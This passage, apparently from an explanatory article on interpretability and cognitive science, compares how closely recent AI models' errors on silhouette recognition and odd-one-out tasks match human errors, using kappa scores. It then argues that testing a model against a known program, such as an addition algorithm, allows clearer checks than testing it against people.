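A single average over all conditions, like the one behind the 2021 ranking, hides this reversal. The hardest conditions should not count, since people were only guessing in them. The 2021 study had already left out conditions in which people were right less than 20% of the time.

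Athreya and Malladi tested the newest models in these studies, using silhouettes. Four of them exceeded the average kappa between two people, 0.489: Claude Opus 4.6 (0.589), GPT-5.4 (0.536), GPT-5.5 (0.510) and GPT-5.4 Pro (0.493). When the researchers scored each person against the average of the other nine, the results ranged from 0.313 to 0.616, so these models agreed with the group about as well as a typical person did. On silhouettes, the best models have closed the gap that Geirhos and colleagues found in 2020.

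Newer versions were not always closer to people. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.329 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.389, although all three versions of Opus had similar accuracy. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the test had only 80 silhouettes. With that few images, a kappa of about 0.5 between two systems would have a confidence interval roughly 0.45 wide.

Agreement with people on silhouettes is also a poor guide to agreement on other tasks. Athreya and Malladi showed the same models three objects and asked which was the odd one out. Claude Opus 4.6, the most human-like model on silhouettes, made the same choice as most people 40% of the time, compared with 39% for always picking the first object. GPT-5.5 did best, at 56%.

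### When the reference is a program

Many of the problems in this research arise because the networks are compared with people. One person can classify perhaps a thousand images in an experiment, while a candidate algorithm can add a million pairs of numbers. Researchers can therefore distinguish neighbouring candidates, as they could not with neighbouring networks in the 2021 ranking, provided that the network takes little compute to run and the candidates predict different errors.

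People also differ from one another. On the silhouettes, kappa between two people ranged from 0.15 to 0.81, so the human average depends heavily on who took part, unlike the ceiling for a candidate algorithm.

The bigger difference is that nobody knows exactly how people recognize objects. If a network agrees poorly with them, the score doesn't show which step is different, and even a network that agrees well only resembles a system whose procedure is still unknown. Researchers also can't check whether their analysis would identify a network that works like a person, because they have no such network to test it on. With addition, they can check this by simulation, running the analysis on a candidate algorithm in place of the network. They can also change one step of a candidate, such as what it does when the carry is uncertain, and see whether the agreement improves.

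The problems that Wolff and Qian and their colleagues found with inputs and answers remain when the candidate is a program. A language model may read 147 as a single unit, while the candidate reads three separate digits. The model's answer can also depend on whether the investigator takes its most likely output or a random sample. Either could lower the agreement even if the candidate correctly describes the model's arithmetic. Before rejecting the candidate, it is worth repeating the comparison with spaces between the digits and with both ways of choosing the answer.
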